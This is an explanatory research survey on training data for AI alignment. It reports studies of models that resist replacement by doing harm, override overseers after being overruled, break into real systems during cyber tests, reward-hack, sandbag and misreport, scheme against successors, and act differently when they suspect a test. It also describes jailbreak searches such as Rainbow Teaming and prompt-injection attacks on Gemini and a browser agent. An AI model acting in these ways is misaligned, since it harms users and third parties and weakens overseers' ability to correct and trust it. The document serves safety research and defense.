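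The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese chats contained no examples of either, and models trained on the documents but not the chats showed the intended values less clearly. Training on background documents can therefore help determine which lesson a model learns when several fit the same examples equally well, as in the leap-year conversation.

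For a more serious case, they wrote a specification (a document that describes intended behavior) on how a model should regard its own replacement, trained two open models on documents about it, and then fine-tuned them on single-exchange chats. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learned that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

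| Model | Before | Chats with written-out reasoning | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about one-fortieth as much chat data to reach the same misbehavior rate, not counting the 41 million tokens in the documents themselves. The documents helped less as the amount of chat data grew. With the largest amounts, Qwen3-32B's misbehavior rate was close to zero even without documents, as long as its chats included written-out reasoning.

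Li and colleagues also compared specifications built on the same five rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% when the specification added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the reasons behind the original five. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, although more detailed rules also helped.

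### How easily the effect disappears

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of the method. In its invented setting, a model assigns ships to trade routes, either to maximize profit or to follow a charter of rules. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

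The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the model made a profitable choice that broke the charter. The share of choices that followed the charter dropped to 13%. The other 98% of the examples did not show which aim should win. A few wrong answers can therefore do great damage when the rest of the data is ambiguous. The altered model still discussed and endorsed the charter in chat about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have exposed the change.

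Training on the documents generalized poorly to rules that the model had not seen demonstrated. The charter had seven rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Training on documents about the other two raised GLM's compliance with them from 19% to 53%, and raised compliance in Gemma-3-27B, another open model, from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank further when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. Their fictional shipping company is simpler than the settings deployed models face, and they acknowledge that AI companies may use better versions of the method.

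OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports mixed results. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The effect of Anthropic's documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but those documents described a specific constitution and were used to train different models, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

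### What the honeypots leave out

Most of the evidence for Anthropic's recipe comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, wrote the data and ran the tests. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments exactly because Claude's weights are not public. The study by Li and colleagues is not fully independent either, because Jonathan Kutasov, a lead author on *Teaching Claude Why*, advised them. But their study uses open models, which others can retrain.

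The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks systematic evidence about larger ones. It also warns that the recipe would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks reward cheating. The main comparisons use three staged scenarios, and Anthropic says it cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations it did not test.

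A later search shows that a few scenarios can miss other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set in a fictional AI lab, where a model acting as a research assistant had objected to an experiment and its superiors had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a perfect score on the blackmail test, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2.

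The Claude models told the team each time, which is much less serious than blackmail, and some readers may sympathize with them. But the models still overrode the people in charge. A result of 8 in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from 22% to 61%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario partly by trying versions on Opus 4.5, so they warn against using these rates to rank models.

### Real break-ins during cybersecurity tests

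In 2026, Claude models newer than Opus 4.5 gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onward. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, involving early and final versions of released models and one internal research model.

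Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the filters that protect Anthropic's released products but, according to Anthropic, had their normal safety training.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package instead. One leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to enter a real security company's database. Mythos 5 wrote throughout that the internet was simulated.

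When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from this session one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models pursued their own goals or tried to evade oversight, so these incidents are a different kind of failure from the blackmail scenario.

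The audits before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and had no solution within the permitted systems. Each run also involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Like the earlier grid, the audits covered only scenarios someone had thought of.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The auditing program tries to provoke misbehavior, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that the scenario was fake.

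### What the investigation found about training

Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models, for example when a model decided that breaking a rule was fine because the tests would not check for it. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding this reasoning.

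Anthropic's researchers also point out that many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and they raise the possibility that this makes the models more likely to assume they are in one when unsure. The puzzle-playing model in the study by Lin and colleagues similarly learned to ignore move names that never changed in training. If Claude rarely acts on real systems during training, it has little reason to learn to tell them apart from simulations.

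The clearest evidence about training data concerns tasks that teach a model when to stop. Anthropic makes some of these by taking an ordinary task, adding a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This is a counterfactual variation because the obstacle changes the right response from persisting to stopping. A model trained on too many impossible tasks may give up on possible ones, a risk similar to over-refusal.

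That concern shaped Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. It also changed the second version's reward to discourage unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. Some weak evidence at the time suggested that the tasks made the model lazy.

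Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and doubts that they caused the laziness. It says their removal "likely did contribute" to the model's unusually poor behavior. In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic continued training a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, using a broader set of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model reached 4.1 from the same starting point. This is good evidence that the tasks reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests, but it cannot show that they would have prevented the incident.

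Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest scores for biased reasoning of the models compared. Anthropic had not tracked this behavior closely until it investigated the incidents, so it credits the improvement to training changes made for other reasons. Scores on the new scenarios will be harder to interpret for future models, because Anthropic has added the scenarios to its standard pre-release tests and is expanding its training on impossible tasks. A low score could again come partly from practice on similar cases.

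## Extending safety data from chat to tool use

Anthropic blamed the blackmail on safety data that consisted almost entirely of chats. If that is right, a model can behave well in conversation after safety training and still do harm as an *agent*, using tools over many steps to finish a task. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by giving chat-style safety training to models that already behaved badly, then testing them as agents. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained models on one narrow kind of agent task and measured how far the good behavior carried over to other tasks.

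### Models that learn to cheat on coding tests

In reinforcement learning (RL), a coding model earns its reward when its program passes tests. *Reward hacking* means earning that reward without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that could make a program quit early with the code that signals success, make it return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or add a settings file that changes how the testing software reports failures.

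The researchers wanted to know how cheating affects a model, so they made the tricks easy to find. They described the tricks in some models' prompts and trained other models beforehand on invented documents that explained them. Both groups then went through RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that the tricks could exploit.

Models that learned to cheat on the exercises also misbehaved on unrelated tests, which included chances to frame a colleague and to disrupt a program that monitors the model. This is the emergent misalignment described earlier, but here the models saw no examples of malicious behavior, and a careless developer could reward the same tricks by accident.

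### What chat training left in place

The researchers then used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard chatbot training method that rewards the replies people prefer. The prompts looked like ordinary chats. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this *context-dependent misalignment*. A developer who tested only in chat would have thought the model was repaired.

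The leap-year chatbot would show the same pattern if it maintained in conversation that 1900 was not a leap year, but added February 29, 1900 to a calendar file whenever someone insisted on it in a comment in the file.

Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the pattern on a small scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without saying so, which makes the model give malicious answers to everyday questions. They then trained it on 10,000 chats with helpful and harmless replies, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. That is roughly ten answers in 2,400, so little of the problem was left, but the researchers would have missed it if they had asked only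 the standard questions.

The effect was much larger when harmful and harmless examples were mixed in one training set. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions with the coding instruction and to fewer than 0.4% without it. The cue can also be very slight. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes that contained poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

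Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful examples shift a model's general behavior and also tie bad behavior to particular features of the examples, such as code templates. Later training on ordinary chats reverses the general shift but may not remove the behavior tied to those features. A developer who does not know which harmful examples the model saw is unlikely to guess which features trigger the behavior, and could keep adding chats and chat tests for a long time without finding them.

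### Comparing the remedies

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage during RL. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this task. The model can still learn to cheat, but cheating no longer means breaking the rules, so the habit should spread less. Strict warnings against hacking seem to backfire. They increased sabotage and lying, according to The Decoder's report on the study, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Presumably a model that earns rewards for cheating after such a warning also learns to disobey.

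The table gives the results as Dubiński and colleagues report them.

| Remedy | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|
| RLHF with chat-like prompts | Gone on chat-like tests, up to 70% left on some agentic tests |
| Inoculation prompt during RL | 75% to 90% lower |
| Adding the permission to finished transcripts, then supervised fine-tuning | Still present, especially on agentic tests |

The 70% figure describes the worst agentic tests and the 75% to 90% figure describes a reduction in overall misalignment, so the two are not quite comparable. Inoculation prompting still looks like the stronger remedy, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

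Inoculation prompting may itself leave cues that trigger misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which kept the model's ordinary answers free of misalignment. But misaligned answers came back under harmless system prompts, including one that asked the model to be direct and honest. Conditions closer to Anthropic's reduced the problem. In an experiment with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's replies, and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% when the training data included written-out reasoning and 6.3% when the reasoning was removed.

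Inoculation changes how the model interprets cheating, but it doesn't fill the gap in the safety data. The direct way to fill it is to add agent tasks. Anthropic's later experiment with added tool descriptions did part of this and brought a small improvement.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of UK AISI rebuilt the experiment with open models, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most training runs. When the models had only read about the tricks in synthetic documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

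The wider misalignment varied widely between behaviors. One version of the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of tests but disrupted its monitor in only 4%, and it averaged 12.8% across all tests. The larger Olmo model averaged about 6%. Golechha and colleagues also had to replace the original graders, which had counted gibberish and responses that misread the question as misalignment when grading open models. Their experiment ends with the RL stage, so it supports the claim that cheating can spread into other misbehavior but does not test the repair.

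Even that first claim may depend on the training method. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat through RL alone and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

The split between chat and tool use appears again in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), which trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a short constitution that includes a rule against gaming evaluations. On text tasks with an obvious flaw in the scoring, such as a thank-you note that earns points for each phrase like "grateful", the trained model exploited the flaw less often than the original. But on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only cheating can pass them, it cheated about as often as the original.

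Khursheed and colleagues next ran RL in coding environments that reward cheating. On one set of impossible tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. They still cheated less on the text tasks, so the constitution's rule held in the conversation-like setting but failed in coding, at least for this one small model.

Safety behavior that a model learns in such tasks can transfer more broadly. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes RL tasks in which some way of breaking the rules earns more reward than any honest solution. It reports that safety behavior carried over to new tasks and scenarios, different wording, and different limits on what the model may do. Violations also carried over to new tasks and scenarios, so broad transfer helps only if training rewards the right behavior.

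### A page of principles and matched pairs

OpenAI and Apollo Research studied a different failure, *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Current models rarely do this in any sustained way, so the researchers measured *covert actions*, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model had to judge a transcript in which it had deliberately underperformed. It recognized what it had done, decided that nobody could check its reasoning, and reported that it had not underperformed.

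The written principles are half a page to a page long. The central one forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to assume that an unclear case is a violation, and to refuse and raise the problem openly if it cannot comply. The last one rules out excuses such as the greater good.

*Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, describes training tasks in which the model cannot finish its assignment without secretly breaking a rule. The right response is to decline and say why. Because a model could also learn to decline everything, the researchers built near-identical tasks in which the conflict has an honest solution and the model should finish the job. These pairs are counterfactual variations, like the questions about 1900 and 2000.

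Training had four steps:

1. Put the principles in the prompt and have the model attempt the tasks.
2. Keep the attempts in which the model acted openly and reasoned from the principles.
3. Fine-tune the model on these attempts with the principles removed from the prompt.
4. Run RL on similar tasks, rewarding the model's actions and ignoring its reasoning.

The third step resembles Anthropic's method of deleting the extra instructions before training. In the fourth step, the researchers ignored the model's reasoning because a model rewarded for acceptable reasoning may learn to hide unacceptable reasoning. They also checked that the tasks' scoring could distinguish a copy of a model that always behaved honestly from one that always cheated.

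### Tests that other researchers built

The training covered only one kind of covert action, secret rule-breaking. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test was much broader, with 26 evaluations and over 180 environments. They tested for behaviors such as sabotage, deliberate underperformance, reward hacking and false statements of fact, in settings including software engineering, company work and strategic games. Different researchers built them with different methods. This is a harder test than A3's OOD set, whose prompts came from the same program as the training data.

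| Share of test runs | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

In the first row, the rate falls about 30-fold in both models. The counts are conservative because people read the reasoning behind every flagged run and counted only runs that showed a clear intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates, leaving the relative reduction about the same.

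This is unusually wide transfer from narrow data. OpenAI attributes it to the principles, which the trained model quotes when reasoning about unfamiliar situations. If that is right, the written reasons were general enough to partly make up for the lack of variety in the tasks. That would fit Anthropic's finding that models learn more from reasons than from actions alone.

Some serious failures remained. In some runs the model never considered the principles, and in others it cited them and deceived anyway. In very rare cases it invented a principle, for example by claiming that the first principle required it to lie. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) concludes that the method is not sufficient for future models.

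Before the anti-scheming training, Apollo Research also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The training largely suppressed the goal, and the model sometimes announced its sabotage instead of hiding it. Further probing found cases where the model still pursued the goal covertly. The researchers had not taught the model to resist the training, so this was an easy version of the problem.

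In a separate experiment, o4-mini was trained further on coding tasks after its anti-scheming training, using more than 100 times as much computation. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% measured before the anti-scheming training. The share of runs in which it cited the principles fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and in some cases it reasoned that finishing the task mattered more than being open.

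### Did the models only recognize the tests?

Hobbhahn points out that the scores would be the same whether the model learned not to deceive or learned to be honest whenever a situation looks like a test of honesty. Only the first lesson would protect users. The second row of the table shows that the models mentioned being tested more often after training, so the second lesson is a real possibility.

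The researchers counted a run as evaluation-aware only if its reasoning clearly referred to a test of alignment or honesty, so a remark that the situation might be a simulation did not count. They then edited o3's reasoning to see whether awareness affected its behavior. The rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24% when they removed references to a test, and fell from 24% to 18% when they added such references to reasoning that had none. The transcript of Hobbhahn's talk labels these figures as awareness, but OpenAI's description indicates that they measure covert actions.

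These figures allow a rough estimate of how much awareness could explain. Suppose that recognizing a test cuts the rate of covert actions by a fraction d, and that the model recognizes a test in a share q of runs. A rate of r₀ then becomes

$$r = r_0\,(1 - q\,d)$$

The first edit gives d = 1 − 13/24, or about 0.46, and the second gives d = 1 − 18/24 = 0.25. If the trained o3 recognized every test (q = 1), awareness would lower its rate from 13% to between 7% and 10%, but the actual rate was 0.4%. So awareness of this strength could explain at most about half of the improvement. If the model recognized tests only when it said so, awareness would explain about 1% of the improvement, because such remarks became only 2.2 percentage points more common.

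The estimate assumes that recognizing a test affects the trained model as much as it affected the model in the editing experiment, but training may have strengthened that effect. If a model had learned to always be honest when it noticed a test, its d would be close to 1, and the estimate could not rule out test awareness as the full explanation.

OpenAI also tested deception in chats that resemble its real traffic, for example when ChatGPT claims to have solved a task that it has not. The anti-scheming training lowered the deception rate in these chats from 31.4% to 14.2%, a cut of 55%, compared with 97% on the staged tests. The model's awareness of being tested could explain the smaller gain on more realistic prompts, but so could ordinary narrow learning, since the training consisted of agent tasks. OpenAI also warns that the two tests use different methods.

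### Awareness without safety training

Awareness of being tested can also grow without safety training. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model that OpenAI had trained only for ability, and the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn reports 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the same strict measure. Anthropic had trained that model on near-copies of the blackmail test, but it is not known whether this contributed.

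*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up published by OpenAI, examined that training run, which was part of o3's development. It counted all reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring that lies outside the story of the task, a broader category than awareness of a test. This reasoning grew during the run on both alignment tests and capability tests. Some of it was hard to spot because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking.

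They then compared the model from the end of that run with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training, including ordinary alignment training but not the anti-scheming method. The results differ sharply between tests. The middle columns show the share of runs in which the model reasoned about graders or oversight, and the last two show the share in which it took misaligned actions.

| Test | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
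|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about oversight fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The log test looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing those thoughts down. In the second test, the model thought about oversight more but behaved worse, so thinking about oversight does not reliably produce good behavior.

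Evidence from other models is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of a model with near-zero misalignment on tests, in which suppressing the internal activity associated with this awareness increased misbehavior. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a cheating Olmo model it was under evaluation reduced its misalignment more than telling it to behave well, though they tested only two models and do not trust the size of the effect. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

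Part of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring different things. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes how often a model mentions a test unprompted from how well it can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. The first measure misses any recognition the model leaves unsaid, and the second doesn't show whether the model uses its ability. According to the case study, some awareness may be unavoidable, because a model offered a chance to do something catastrophic can reasonably suspect a test.

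*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

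## Searching for further failures to train on

Developers finished most of the training sets described so far before the repaired model existed, so those sets could not contain the failures that the repair left behind. Adversarial data synthesis looks for these in a loop:

1. Search for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. Keep the failures that differ from the ones already collected.
3. Write a good response to each and train the model on them.
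4. Search again, this time against the retrained model.

Without step 2, the search would probably keep returning the same trick in different words, because reusing a weakness is easier than finding a new one. Step 4 also serves as a test, which is missing from both imitating an observed attack and A3's search by adaptive hypotheses.

### One best attack per cell

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) made variety a requirement of the search. They attacked models from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the algorithm is still a clear example of this approach.

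They drew a grid with ten categories of harm, such as fraud, on one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play, on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, the most effective one found so far. To improve the grid, the program repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the grid at random, and pick a different cell to improve, favoring cells whose prompts work badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell, first its category of harm and then its style.
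3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the prompt it came from.
4. Give the new prompt to the target model.
5. Have a judge model compare the answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful one.

The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one because once a prompt reaches the maximum score, the search has no way to identify a better one. Moving prompts between cells also helps because an attack that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. Two simpler versions of the search, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cell, found fewer successful attacks.

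After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid got harmful answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Without the wording check in step 3, the figure rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, with an average overlap of 0.79 instead of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rate of a search that ignores variety therefore overstates how useful its prompts are for training.

Failures found on one model may be of little use for repairing another, so a developer with a fairly safe model can't rely on those found on a weaker one. Prompts that the search found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 7B 64% of the time, but prompts found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time.

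The judge's mistakes also end up in the data. On 100 answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (83%). In a separate experiment on cyberattacks, the automatic judges counted every prompt as a success, but human experts confirmed only 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target.

### What the second search found

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, which gave them 1,500 prompts. A larger model wrote refusals to the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on these. The attack success rate on the 300 prompts from the other three runs fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. The success rate of attacks from a different automated method fell from 14% to zero. Scores on tests of math and general knowledge dropped by less than one point.

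The researchers then reran the whole search against the retrained model, and 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. They could not have learned this from the 300 test prompts, because the same program had written both those and the training prompts against the old model. The retraining was still worthwhile, because the same effort had previously found successful prompts for 92% of the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to lower the rate more, but they stopped after one.

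Their training set consisted entirely of harmful prompts and refusals. They checked for lost helpfulness mainly with a score from another model, which fell only from 0.518 to 0.513. This small drop is weak reassurance, because the chatbot that Xue and colleagues trained only on refusals went on to refuse every harmless rewrite.

The same search also works for failures unrelated to harmful requests. Samvelyan and colleagues used it to find trivia questions that Llama 2 7B got wrong. The axes were topic, question word and length, and a larger model supplied the right answers.

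### Instructions hidden in an email

An AI agent that reads email has to tell its user's instructions apart from text from strangers, and current models do this imperfectly. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a user asks for a summary of new mail, and one message contains instructions to forward private information to the attacker.

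Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. They made the data in three steps:

1. They wrote a large set of conversations with different tools, histories and kinds of private information.
2. They ran three automated attack methods, then had a language model use the successful attacks as examples for writing thousands more.
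3. For each successful attack, they ran the model again with a warning in its prompt and kept the replies that ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked.

In this data's good replies, the agent does not refuse the task. It summarizes the email as requested and does not follow the attacker's instruction, so each example also trains it to be useful. Shi and colleagues used these replies for supervised fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning against attacks. To test whether the training generalized to other tools, they trained on the email tool and held out the calendar tool.

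They first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were not in the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

They then ran the attack methods again, against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each method's best attack stole the user's passport number, first for Gemini 2.0 and then Gemini 2.5.

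| How the method searches | Email tool (in training) | Calendar tool (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Branches out from promising attacks and drops weak ones | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| One model proposes attacks and another criticizes them | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Adds random fragments of text | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, though Shi and colleagues incorrectly call this a reduction of about 47%. The top row matters most because an attacker needs only one method that works, and in that row the training made almost no difference for the calendar tool. The researchers say that without the new attacks they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

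The zero in the bottom row also doesn't show that the model was safe, since another method succeeded 94.6% of the time in the same scenario. A defense can make a particular search fail by giving it poor feedback, even if the model is still vulnerable. When Shi and colleagues tested eight other defenses on Gemini 2.0, old attacks did better than newly adapted ones in 8 of 24 comparisons, so developers should try both.

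The table compares two models that differ in much more than this training, so it can't isolate the training's effect. Shi and colleagues point out that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater ability hid part of the benefit.

In the calendar scenario, a plain warning in the prompt worked surprisingly well. With the warning, the strongest attack method succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, compared with 94.6% on the retrained Gemini 2.5 without it. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. But the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, so it would get in the way when a user wants the agent to share some. Shi and colleagues recommend training as one layer of protection among several and do not expect it to make a model immune.

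### An attacker that learns

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar effort for an agent that clicks and types in the user's web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of what the agent would think and do. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. People outside the company cannot see the agent's full reasoning, which gives OpenAI's search an advantage over theirs.

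According to OpenAI, the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that had not come up in testing by people or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. By December 2025, it had released a version of the agent trained this way to all users of the browser. OpenAI describes the process as continuous, with updated agents training against its best attacker.

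It is hard to judge how well this works because OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the training. A spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*. The updated safeguards did block the resignation attack, but that is the weakest test. The most important result in the Gemini study was the gap between old and new attacks, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure.

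### Many answers to one prompt

A search can also keep the prompt fixed and look through the model's answers. Language models choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a harmful answer has probability ρ, the chance of at least one among N answers is

$$1-(1-\rho)^N$$

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training often makes harmful answers rare without removing them. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time, the chance of finding at least one harmful answer is about 6% in 64 answers and 64% in 1,024.

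Writing out 1,024 answers to every prompt is expensive, and most of them will be similar refusals. Hajra and colleagues therefore start with 1,024 short openings, keep 256 of them, extend these, keep 64, and finish only those. At each stage they look for the set A of n partial answers that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in A} q(s) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(s_i, s_j)$$

The first term is the average quality q, measured by how probable the model finds the text, which filters out gibberish. The second is the average distance d in meaning between pairs of answers, and λ sets how much that variety counts. The selection doesn't use a harmfulness judge, so it can keep kinds of failure that a judge would overlook. Averaged over four models and four sets of harmful requests, 64 answers chosen this way included at least one harmful answer for 96% of prompts, compared with 70% for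 64 ordinary random answers.

They then tested whether the more varied failures made better training data. They collected harmful answers with each of three sampling methods and retrained the same model on each collection, using reinforcement learning with refusals as the good examples. To test each retrained model, they drew 64 answers per prompt by ordinary random sampling and counted an attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

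| Source of the harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 75% |
| Ordinary random sampling | 36% |
| Diverse beam search, which varies the wording of parallel drafts | 41% |
| Selection for differences in meaning | 24% |

Hajra and colleagues credit the wider range of failures for the better result. They used the same training method each time, which makes this comparison more controlled than most. But the training sets probably also differed in size, because their search method tends to find more harmful answers than ordinary sampling does.

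The beam search result suggests that the size of the collection is not the whole explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, beam search found harmful answers to more prompts than ordinary sampling did, but the answers were more alike. If Qwen2.5-7B was the retrained model (it also started at 75% on one set of requests), the larger but more repetitive collection did slightly worse. The gaps are small, though. If this test used 100 prompts, as the other experiments did, 24% and 36% differ by 12 prompts, and 36% and 41% by five.

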